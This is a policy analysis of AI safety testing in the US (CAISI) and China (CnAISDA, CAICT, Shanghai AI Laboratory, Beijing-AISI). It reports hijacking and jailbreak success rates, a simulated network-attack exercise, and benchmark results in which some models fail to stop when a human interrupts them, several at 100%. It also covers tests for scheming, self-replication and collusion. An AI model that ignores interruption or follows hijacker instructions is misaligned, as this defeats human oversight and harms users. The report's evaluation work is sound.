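The first report compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow a hijacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

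Later reports gave less space to political bias. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. It warned against comparing these scores with those from September because it had added questions to the test. The Moonshot model was no more biased than an earlier DeepSeek model in Chinese and less biased in English, so this result does not support the Just Security article's claim that the bias deepens with every new Chinese model.

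The May report introduced the combined score, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own benchmarks implied about two. The eight-month figure is only loosely comparable with the six months for GLM-5.2, because CAISI changed its benchmarks in between, dropping a test of abstract reasoning on which DeepSeek did poorly and adding ExploitBench. The lower figure for GLM-5.2 therefore may not mean that the gap is closing.

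CAISI and UK AISI published the latest report faster than any before it, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and before the date by which the company had promised the weights. Publishing this early meant narrower testing. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited what they could run, and its combined cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3 scored 32% there, ahead of GLM-5.2, but never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models did so on about half of the 41 tasks. The assessment puts GLM-5.2 at 24%, up from 21.4% in the report published a week earlier, and gives no reason for the difference. The difference would not change the ranking, but it is larger than the stated margin of error.

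### Criticism of the framing and the method

Most of the public criticism concerns the first DeepSeek report. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called it a political "hit piece" that used fear to attack open research, and objected that there was no evidence of back doors, spyware or data theft. NIST's announcement reports none. Its findings concern how easily outsiders can misuse or mislead the models, which is a real weakness but different from sabotage by the developer.

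The Commerce Department made the report easy to criticize as political. In NIST's announcement, Lutnick described it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and declared that "American AI dominates". South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) then said that the report itself described Chinese models as "adversary AI". CAISI's own wording was much more careful. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, the center called the results preliminary, acknowledged limitations in its measurements and said that it was not asserting the superiority of any model.

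A more technical suspicion is that CAISI picks the tests on which Chinese models do badly. In May 2026, CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. If that is true, it did not choose tests by their outcome, but outsiders still cannot check scores on a private test such as PortBench. This drawback is reasonable to accept because keeping a test private helps keep its questions out of training data. DeepSeek is hardly a neutral judge either, since it chose the benchmarks in its own technical report.

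The best evidence against the "hit piece" charge is that CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese models. In 2025 it found that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but by May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. Its finding that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking is another example. CAISI seems to report its results honestly, though the politicians who announce them choose which to repeat.

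### Outside partners

CAISI builds only some of its tests. ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University, and SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience come from OpenAI, whose models are among those CAISI compares. NIST reports that the center also has a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined and an arrangement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI that the government buys.

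DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, shows how such a partnership divides the work. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry, Scale had experts write the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and a Scale researcher worked alongside the center. Scale then tested the models itself. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, said the government should interpret the results and make the policy decisions.

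This is an efficient way for a small center to get a test it might not have had the staff to write, but it is not necessarily quick. CAISI's predecessor and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025, and the partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, came out more than a year and a half later. Scale also has a commercial interest in this arrangement. Fenkell said that the company could "easily" do the same in any field the government cares about.

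### Autonomy and loss of control

Little is known about whether CAISI tests for loss of control. The center's December 2025 list of projects includes evaluations in cyber, chemistry and biology, as well as work on the security of AI agents, but it doesn't mention testing whether a model would resist correction or copy itself. NIST's research post on agents that cheat in evaluations covers a related problem. The agreement with Microsoft covers "unexpected behaviors", a phrase broad enough to include loss of control. CAISI may be testing for it in classified or unpublished evaluations.

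The published test that reveals most about autonomy is a cyber exercise called "The Last Ones", which UK AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi K3. The model must attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The simulated network has no defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

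This measures whether a model can carry out a long attack when told to. A model that had escaped its operators would need that kind of skill, but the exercise does not show whether it would act without instructions. The hijacking tests do not show this either, because in them the model follows an attacker's instructions.

The incident guidance of 16 October 2026 defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the means of human oversight or the limits their operator has set on the task. According to The Vanguard USA, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies ask developers to voluntarily report such incidents and near misses to CAISI and an NSA center. CAISI could therefore learn about loss of control from companies' incident reports before it has a published test for it.

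### Limits on what CAISI can do

Computing resources affect the scores as well as the number of tests. CAISI capped the text a model could process on each task. For PortBench and the hacking puzzles, the limit was a weighted total of 1 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). The limit for "The Last Ones" was 100 million. A model that fails a task under a low limit may succeed under a higher one. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part for this reason. Its results are better read as a comparison of models under equal conditions than as a measure of the most a model can do.

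Limited staff time slows CAISI's evaluations. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and nine more to publish the results, and anyone could download the model throughout. The Just Security article calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic" and estimates that regular evaluations would cost $60 million a year, several times CAISI's current budget. CAISI produced the Kimi K3 report much faster, but UK AISI helped and the report covered only one field.

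More money would not solve CAISI's problem of access to models. CAISI has no agreement with a Chinese developer, so it would normally get access to a Chinese model only at release. It can test American companies' models before release, for as long as the companies cooperate.

CAISI does not publish most of what it learns in this way. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST reported more than 40 evaluations but gave no results from them. Confidentiality is probably one reason companies share unreleased models, and publishing some findings would help attackers. But other researchers cannot check or build on work they never see, which is why Senator Budd (2026) told the White House that open findings benefit the whole field. A Chinese institution that wanted to compare methods with CAISI would have a detailed account of how the center tests Chinese models, but far less about how it tests American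 ones before release.

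## What is the Chinese association, and how close is it to the state?

A government official has said that the state supports CnAISDA, and its leading figures have served or advised the state for years. But it has no known founding decree, supervising ministry or budget of its own. Its closeness to the state comes mostly from its members and the people who speak for it.

### From rumor to launch

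The idea of a Chinese institute surfaced in June 2024 at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research center. Singer and colleagues report that several Chinese panelists spoke warmly of the idea in response to Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute. A month later the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for five years, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision listed this goal next to pandemics and cybersecurity but did not specify which AI risks the system should address. Many observers took the call as a hint that China would set up a testing institute. AI Frontiers describes the result as more of an engagement platform than a supervision system.

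Someone had apparently decided on a network, and on CnAISDA's present Chinese name for it, months before anyone said publicly who was in it. In September 2024, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide that mentioned a network by that name, which he presented as roughly analogous to an AI safety institute. DigiChina found a website, online by the same month, that used the same Chinese name with a different English one and listed no people or organizations. Yet in November, Elmgren and Guest (2024) wrote in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that China still had no official national institute.

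CnAISDA held its launch event in Paris on 11 February 2025. More than 60 experts took part, over 150 people registered on site and about 140,000 watched online, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, in *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Xue Lan, the institute's dean, chaired the meeting. He said CnAISDA would help carry out China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and represent the Chinese side in dealings with safety institutes elsewhere.

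The institute's account lists no serving minister or vice minister among the distinguished guests. The closest was Hu Guodong, who directs a laboratory for AI applications and evaluation at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing did lead China's official delegation to the summit itself, as Xi Jinping's special envoy, but Geopolitechs, whose author was in Paris, described that delegation as "quite low-key".

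The document that CnAISDA shared at the launch makes six proposals. One is to make the United Nations the central platform for AI governance, with safety institutes in a supporting role. The others are cooperation against misuse by terrorists and criminals, scientific agreement on red lines, shared safety standards, joint research on safeguards, and help for developing countries. In the text that Singer and colleagues reproduce, none of them gives CnAISDA a specific task of its own.

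The English version calls for early warning "thresholds", while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. Someone has to define a threshold and then test for it, so the English wording is a stronger commitment. The difference may be due to loose translation, but foreigners have since quoted the English wording.

### Why a network and not a new agency

The network spared the government from choosing among rival institutions. Singer and colleagues argue that it also leaves the party more flexible on policy, because no institution has a claim to be the national tester and nothing about CnAISDA binds Chinese developers. If the leadership later wants compulsory testing, it can still assign that work to a member institution or a ministry.

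Geopolitechs is less generous and suggests that the association's loose form may simply reflect a lack of unified leadership on safety among Chinese research institutions, and a government that had not decided on its approach or preferred to leave things as they were. The two accounts are largely compatible, since an undecided government has good reason to keep its options open.

Rivalry between ministries may have mattered too, though this is more speculative. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the Ministry of Science and Technology and MIIT have all shaped Chinese AI rules, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's macroeconomic regulator, has recently gained a larger role. A new agency would probably have had to sit under one of them. A network based at a university avoids a fight over which one, and other countries had already shown that a coalition could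 be accepted as a national institute.

### The members

The eight founding members fall into three groups:

- **Universities:** Tsinghua University and Peking University.
- **Laboratories and research institutes, mostly government-backed:** BAAI, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Institutes under MIIT:** the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which advises on policy, works on standards and evaluates AI systems, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

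Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising participant in CnAISDA. It had played little part in international discussions of AI. CCID provides research and services to the government and coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. It also has a branch that works with the military industry. Singer and colleagues guess that CCID may provide the kind of administrative support it gives to industry associations, or that it may represent the "development" in CnAISDA's name among members who care more about safety.

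In March 2025 the US government put BAAI, a member of the association, on the Entity List, which bars organizations under American jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage such contact because it is not entirely clear what is allowed on technical subjects.

Two bodies with similar names are not members of CnAISDA. One is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Singer and colleagues liken to a safety institute for the city of Beijing, and the other is a Shanghai group founded in July 2024. Zeng Yi directs the Beijing institute, but CnAISDA's website lists him as one of its leaders, presumably through his post at the Academy of Sciences. CnAISDA therefore left out some of the groups that had seemed to be seeking the national role, but not necessarily the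 people who ran them.

CnAISDA is centered at Tsinghua University. Its address and telephone number are there, and the university's Institute for AI International Governance publishes its news. Being based at a university does not make CnAISDA independent of the Communist Party. Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, so university research priorities tend to stay in line with national ones, and academics are a normal channel for bringing policy ideas to the leadership.

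### What members have to do

No charter or membership agreement for CnAISDA seems to be public, so the only evidence of its members' obligations is their behavior. They lend it their names and experts, and some host its events. For example, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua organized the Paris launch.

There is no sign that CnAISDA's members must pay dues, share test results or hold a common position. They keep their own identities and work. The 2026 safety assessments that CAICT opened to Chinese companies, described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, were CAICT's own program. A foreign body that reached an understanding with CnAISDA would therefore need to ask which members had agreed to it.

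### The people who speak for it

In 2025, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying was leading Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The center and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language report from the center. Each side has also published three reports on AI terminology to reduce misunderstandings.

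Fu has used her position to call for cooperation and to defend Chinese practice. In her newspaper article on the launch, she disputed the view of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, that publishing the weights of ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. As of June 2025, CnAISDA's website did not mention Fu, its best-known champion, so she had no published post there.

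Andrew Yao brings scientific standing as the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. Xi has praised his work in a public letter. Yao is also one of the bluntest Chinese voices on existential risk. At the 2024 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and warned that without action "we are going to be eliminated".

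Yao helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The fifth took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a news item from another Tsinghua institute, reports that the participants signed a statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks and the spread of biological misuse. They warned that groups with little technical skill might acquire some state-level hacking methods within a year. A nonprofit and an Oxford research institute organized the meeting, and the participants signed as experts, so the statement does not bind their governments.

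Xue Lan has the closest working relationship with policymakers. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an advisory body of the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including the principle that AI should always remain under human control. He was the main drafter of a paper by several Chinese institutions that treated AI safety as a global public good. Singer and colleagues think these three could form part of a formal secretariat if CnAISDA ever gets one.

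### Influence and authority

All three can probably get a hearing in Beijing, but it is hard to show that they have changed policy. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's 24-member top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership's thinking.

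However, the expert who briefed that session was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organization. His university is not a CnAISDA member. Three months later, Zheng told the Shanghai conference that AI that controls its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". China's leaders evidently hear warnings about loss of control from several sources. This is encouraging for CnAISDA's cause but makes its own contribution harder to identify.

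China's leaders listen to Fu, Yao and Xue, but the three have no public mandate to act for the government. Foreign Minister Wang Yi had that authority when he signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China has set up in Shanghai. *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, reports that he signed for the Chinese government in July 2026, alongside representatives of 28 other countries. Fu, Yao and Xue can explain Chinese views to foreigners and carry messages home, but on the public record they cannot commit a ministry to a policy or a company to a test.

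### The evidence of government backing

Two statements support the claim that the government stands behind CnAISDA, both from people who helped to build it. The Tsinghua institute said in its account of the Paris launch that the members had acted with the support of the Chinese government. Fu wrote in February 2025 that CnAISDA was "established with government support".

The third piece of evidence is stronger. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs a center for innovation-driven development at the NDRC, said that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls his statement the first public confirmation by an official.

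Even so, "support" can mean anything from a budget to a lack of objections. As far as Concordia AI reports, Huo did not say which department gave the support or what it consisted of. A month before he spoke, Singer and colleagues wrote that the claim of backing was credible but the exact relationship was unclear. They also mentioned the NDRC as a possible sponsor. Huo's appearance makes that somewhat more likely but does not prove it, since an official can welcome a body that another department oversees.

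Most of what would normally tie an organization to a government is missing from the public record:

| Feature | What is public |
|---|---|
| Founding decree | None known; the launch document is a set of proposals |
| Supervising ministry | None known; the NDRC is a plausible sponsor |
| Budget | None of its own, as of autumn 2025 |
| Full-time staff | None, as of autumn 2025 |
| Secretariat | None known; Tsinghua is the contact point |
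| Director | None known; its website listed ten "experts" without roles in February 2025 |

Such a document or money could still exist. A ministry could have approved the network in an internal notice or paid for its events through Tsinghua's budget, and outsiders might never see either. AI Frontiers noted in autumn 2025 that CnAISDA still had no Chinese-language website. A body that expected to deal with Chinese companies or the Chinese public would want one, so CnAISDA's audience was evidently abroad.

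The state can also influence CnAISDA without issuing a decree. Two of the members belong to a ministry, and DigiChina points out that all eight are subject to state supervision. They probably could not have claimed to represent China abroad for almost two years if the government had objected. The evidence suggests that the government allowed this and, to some degree, encouraged it. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government mainly wanted to take part in international discussions and was less motivated by deep concern about AI safety.

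### Activities since the launch

CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour plenary session on development and safety at the July 2025 conference, where Huo spoke. According to Concordia AI, it was the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on AI safety. An executive vice mayor of Shanghai opened it, and the speakers included Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people might misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning mattered because his academy advises the government and helps write standards, whereas most earlier Chinese warnings of this kind had come from scientists.

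The companies' renewed safety commitments came out of this session. The first five, on subjects such as safety teams, testing and data security, are unchanged from December 2024. The sixth, on frontier safety research, now also covers preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk situations, but it no longer mentions agents or robots and does not specify the frontier risks. The companies also added a seventh commitment, to take part in international dialogue.

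Sources disagree about who signed. Concordia AI counts five new companies, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, besides the original 17. That total would include DeepSeek, which AI Frontiers counts as absent. The commitments' website may have carried over the original names. CAICT and an industry alliance run that website, which also summarizes 43 ways companies carry out the commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to show what any particular company does. CAICT had started collecting them in March, so it seems to have done most of the work behind this achievement, while CnAISDA provided its name and a platform for presenting it.

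A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a smaller and more technical event at the same conference, a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance describes the meeting in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). More than 70 people attended. Yao, who opened the meeting, divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", and presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated evaluation. Other speakers covered safety benchmarks, the assessment of national AI capabilities, and a "maturity model" for safety from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

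Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua bodies. The fourth, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, is not one of CnAISDA's eight founding members. This again suggests that membership matters less in practice than willingness to help with an event.

The guests included members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. It is unclear from the Tsinghua account whether anyone from a foreign safety institute attended. The discussion covered mutual recognition of standards and the role of safety research institutions, but the organizers announced no agreement. There also seems to be no public record of a formal meeting between CnAISDA and a foreign safety institute, though some CnAISDA members have had their own contacts with such institutes.

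CnAISDA's stated program became slightly broader. At the launch, Xue described a body for dialogue and collaboration abroad. In July 2026, the Tsinghua institute wrote that CnAISDA would continue to "advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" and promote safety standards as well as international dialogue. The research presented that evening came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory, so the broader program probably describes work that members already do. The institute announced no new legal status, staff or money, listed the same eight founders, and still called CnAISDA a "collaborative network".

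At the 2026 conference, the leadership focused on the new World AI Cooperation Organization rather than the association. Xi attended and used the opening ceremony to present the new organization as a major Chinese initiative. Yao spent part of 18 July in a different role, chairing the conference's academic meeting, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role* (2026).

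CnAISDA has also been nearly absent from specialist coverage. Between May and the end of October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter ran headlines on the China–US talks, a new safety framework from the standards committee TC260 and the AI regulator's warnings about loss of control, but none that mentioned CnAISDA. Headlines are a crude measure, and a closed-door meeting is not meant to make news. But the party leadership, the regulator and the standards committee made the visible moves during the months when Chinese policy on frontier risks was changing fastest.

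## Who tests frontier models in China?

CnAISDA does not seem to test models itself. Singer and colleagues found the same in June 2025, when three of its members were already evaluating models, and no known CnAISDA announcement since then suggests otherwise. At its July 2026 evening meeting, Andrew Yao argued that trust in AI safety has to come from open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations. But the account of the meeting by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance mentions no model that CnAISDA had tested.

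Testing in China runs on two tracks. Research institutes run tests that companies are free to ignore, and some of these cover weapons and loss of control. Regulators can make companies assess their services before launch, but those assessments are mostly about content. Four bodies stand out on the research track:

| Body | Who is behind it | Founding member of CnAISDA? | Main public testing work |
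|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | The industry ministry, MIIT | Yes | AI Safety Benchmark |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed | Yes | Frontier risk report of July 2025 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed | Yes | FlagSafe platform |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Acts as a safety institute for the city of Beijing | No | ForesightSafety Bench |

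### CAICT's safety assessments

CAICT has the most regular program of the four. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, in which it has a leading role. According to CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026), more than 30 organizations took part, and the benchmark has over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. The benchmark first covered legal red lines, data security and social ethics. In 2025, CAICT reorganized it into five parts, one of them on frontier risks.

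In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. These totals depend heavily on Qwen because it made up most of the sample. CAICT also anonymized most of the detailed results, so they are of little use to customers who want to avoid the riskiest models.

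This round tested how safely models write code. CAICT's report describes a set of more than 15,000 test items for such models, and the round probably used that set. CAICT made risky samples from fragments of open-source software, then used 13 kinds of attack to turn the samples into malicious instructions. The items cover nine programming languages and 14 kinds of task.

The test therefore seems to measure how easily an attacker can get harmful code out of a model, whereas CAISI's run of ExploitBench measured how powerful an attack a model can build. A mediocre model that complies with every request could look dangerous in CAICT's test and harmless in CAISI's.

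CAICT's other published findings mostly concern content and reliability. It reports that every current language model it tested gives false or unfounded output at least 10% of the time, and that models that also handle images do so at least 30% of the time. With the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT tested DeepSeek-R1 and found that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new kind of content risk, presumably because the reasoning can include material that the final answer omits.

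CAICT's own survey of the field suggests that CAICT does little testing for dangerous capabilities, or for autonomy and deception. The survey places the AI Safety Benchmark under content safety. For tests of whether models have reached dangerous levels of capability, it names only American organizations, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group). Its passage on testing for autonomy and deception cites only foreign groups, including Anthropic and Apollo Research. CAICT would probably have mentioned any substantial work of its own. The survey is not a reliable guide to China as a whole, because by then the Shanghai AI Laboratory had published tests in both areas.

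For the 2026 round, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register, planned to test in June and July, and promised certificates and public results. The program had grown to cover AI smartphones, automated security agents and model development platforms. One test measures how much coding an AI system does on its own, which could help in judging autonomy, though the announcement gave few details. No results from this round seem to be public.

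The two rounds probably gave CAICT different kinds of access. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models, so in 2025 CAICT may not have needed permission to test them. Registration could give CAICT access to models that nobody else has, but a company that expects a poor grade can choose not to register.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier risk tests

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested for a wider range of severe risks. Its earlier work includes OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and SALAD-Bench, a set of questions that covers toxic content, manipulation, and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which reviewed these projects in 2024, the laboratory's main purpose was to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs, and safety was not its stated focus.

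In July 2025 the laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an assessment of a group of frontier models in seven areas:

- attacks on computer systems;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- strategic deception and scheming;
- AI research that a system carries out without human control;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

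The last four relate to loss of control. CAISI has not published any test of a model's tendency to do them, so the Chinese public record on this subject is broader than the American one. AI Frontiers judged that the laboratory's evaluations built on best practice elsewhere, and the report cites Inspect, UK AISI's free software package for running evaluations.

Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organization, ran the biological and chemical tests for the laboratory's report and co-wrote the risk framework behind it. Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise, so at least some of China's expertise in testing for weapons risks lies outside the state institutes.

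The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also helps coordinate other testers. He chairs a group that first met on 31 March 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Unlike CnAISDA, the group includes security bodies. Its vice-chairs are from CAICT, the national computer emergency response team (CNCERT), the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring ways for countries to recognize each other's evaluation results.

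### Beijing-AISI and ForesightSafety Bench

Beijing-AISI is outside CnAISDA, but the two are closely connected. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the institute's main public test in *ForesightSafety Bench*. Many of them also list an affiliation with a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a founding member of CnAISDA.

The benchmark covers 94 risks, grouped into 20 "pillars." Seven pillars deal with "fundamental" safety, six of them on harmful content and one on risky behavior by agents. Five cover robots, science, society, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks, including loss of control and self-replication. The remaining eight deal with sectors such as healthcare, finance and government services. The team tested 22 Chinese and American models and ranked 18 of them. It released the benchmark publicly, which lets others check the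 work but also lets developers train on the questions.

For the content pillars, the team put harmful requests to each model directly, then repeated them using five jailbreak methods. A separate agent test checked whether a model stopped when a human told it to during a long task that gave it a strong incentive to continue. The table gives failure rates for seven of the models, so lower is better.

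| Model | Harmful requests, asked directly (%) | Harmful requests, with jailbreaks (%) | Failures to respond properly to interruption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 30.5 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 33.1 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2.3 | 3.5 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7 | 45.3 | 100 |

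Small differences in the first column mean little. Nearly all the underlying scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 questions in each of six categories. DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.3% would then be one bad answer out of 300. The gaps in the second column are too large to dismiss as a difference of a few answers.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 tuned for long reasoning, did much worse than the ordinary version on all three measures. The team takes this as evidence that better reasoning can make a model less safe. One pair of models is weak support for that claim, and the same results include a counterexample. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was far harder to jailbreak than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 1.7% against 33.1%.

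The interruption test is the most relevant to loss of control. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also failed it every time. The tasks are artificial, and a 100% failure rate for models from three very different developers may partly reflect how the team set up the test. Two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-max, are listed in the same column at 0.09 and 0.11, which are probably fractions that should read 9% and 11%.

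Other parts of the benchmark are harder to interpret. To measure how well humans can oversee a model on difficult tasks, the team used GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test. The team reports "violation" rates of 74–79% for two-thirds of the models it tested. Random guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time, yet CAISI found that leading models answer more than 90% of a hard subset of GPQA correctly. Either the team counted something other than wrong answers or the setup was faulty.

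The science results raise a similar doubt. Even without jailbreaks, models failed about a quarter of the time on average, with little difference between them. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no harmful answers in the content test but failed 63% of the pharmacy questions. It may know a lot about drugs and share that knowledge too freely, or the AI model that judged the answers may have counted ordinary medical information as harmful.

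Despite these problems, ForesightSafety Bench shows that a Chinese institute can run a broad set of tests on foreign as well as domestic models. The institute probably used the same services as paying customers, since Tong and colleagues do not mention special access to unreleased models.

### BAAI's testing platform

BAAI is unusual because it both develops advanced AI and studies its safety. In May 2026 it launched FlagSafe, a platform that brings together safety research from Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and others. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) lists three lines of work: red teams that attack models, blue teams that defend them, and "white-box" study.

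White-box methods examine a model's parameters and internal activity, not only its answers. They could reveal problems that a model's behavior does not show, but they work only when the tester has the model's weights. So far, FlagSafe's tools are better documented than its results on particular models.

### What the regulator can demand

Unlike these institutes, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, has the power to require security assessments. A company must complete one and file its service with the authorities before it launches a generative AI service for the public. CAICT describes this system as a chain of algorithm filings, security assessments and special enforcement campaigns, such as a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. The requirement covers public services, so it seems not to apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

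Chinese AI companies assess their own models. Singer and colleagues explain that the 2023 rules on generative AI require these assessments mainly to prevent politically sensitive content. A technical standard from TC260, the national standards committee, sets out the tests in more detail. According to IAPS, the tests cover bias, privacy violations and political control over what a model produces.

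An early draft of that standard also mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. As of 2024, TC260 had begun turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, but the first draft of the new version left those risks out.

The Cyberspace Administration has since issued rules on several narrower subjects. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report published in November, lists China's targeted rules as those on generative AI services, the labeling of AI-generated content, human-like interaction, and agents. The last two date from April and May 2026. The human-like interaction rules concern services such as AI companions. CAICT's main worry about these services is emotional dependence.

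The rules on agents look closest to addressing loss of control, since agents act with little supervision. But they are "implementation opinions", which usually guide officials and companies without themselves creating detailed legal duties. None of the four subjects includes a requirement to test whether a frontier model would resist correction or copy itself.

Zhang Linghan is a law professor who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. In an interview that ChinAI summarized in early 2026, she said that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

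The authorities paid more attention to severe risks during 2026. In April, TC260 made agent safety one of its priorities for the year. By September, the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks, and TC260 had issued version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework, according to headlines from Concordia AI. TC260's earlier risk management framework was voluntary and already discussed humans losing control of advanced systems. The new edition is a sign of official concern, but there is no good evidence that it makes such tests compulsory.

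CNCERT may be building a more practical form of oversight. On 18 May 2026 it announced an AI cybersecurity testing initiative under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026) classes the initiative as a "testing requirement" with the status "under deliberation". The initiative could give a state security body direct experience of testing models, although cybersecurity is only one of the risks to test for.

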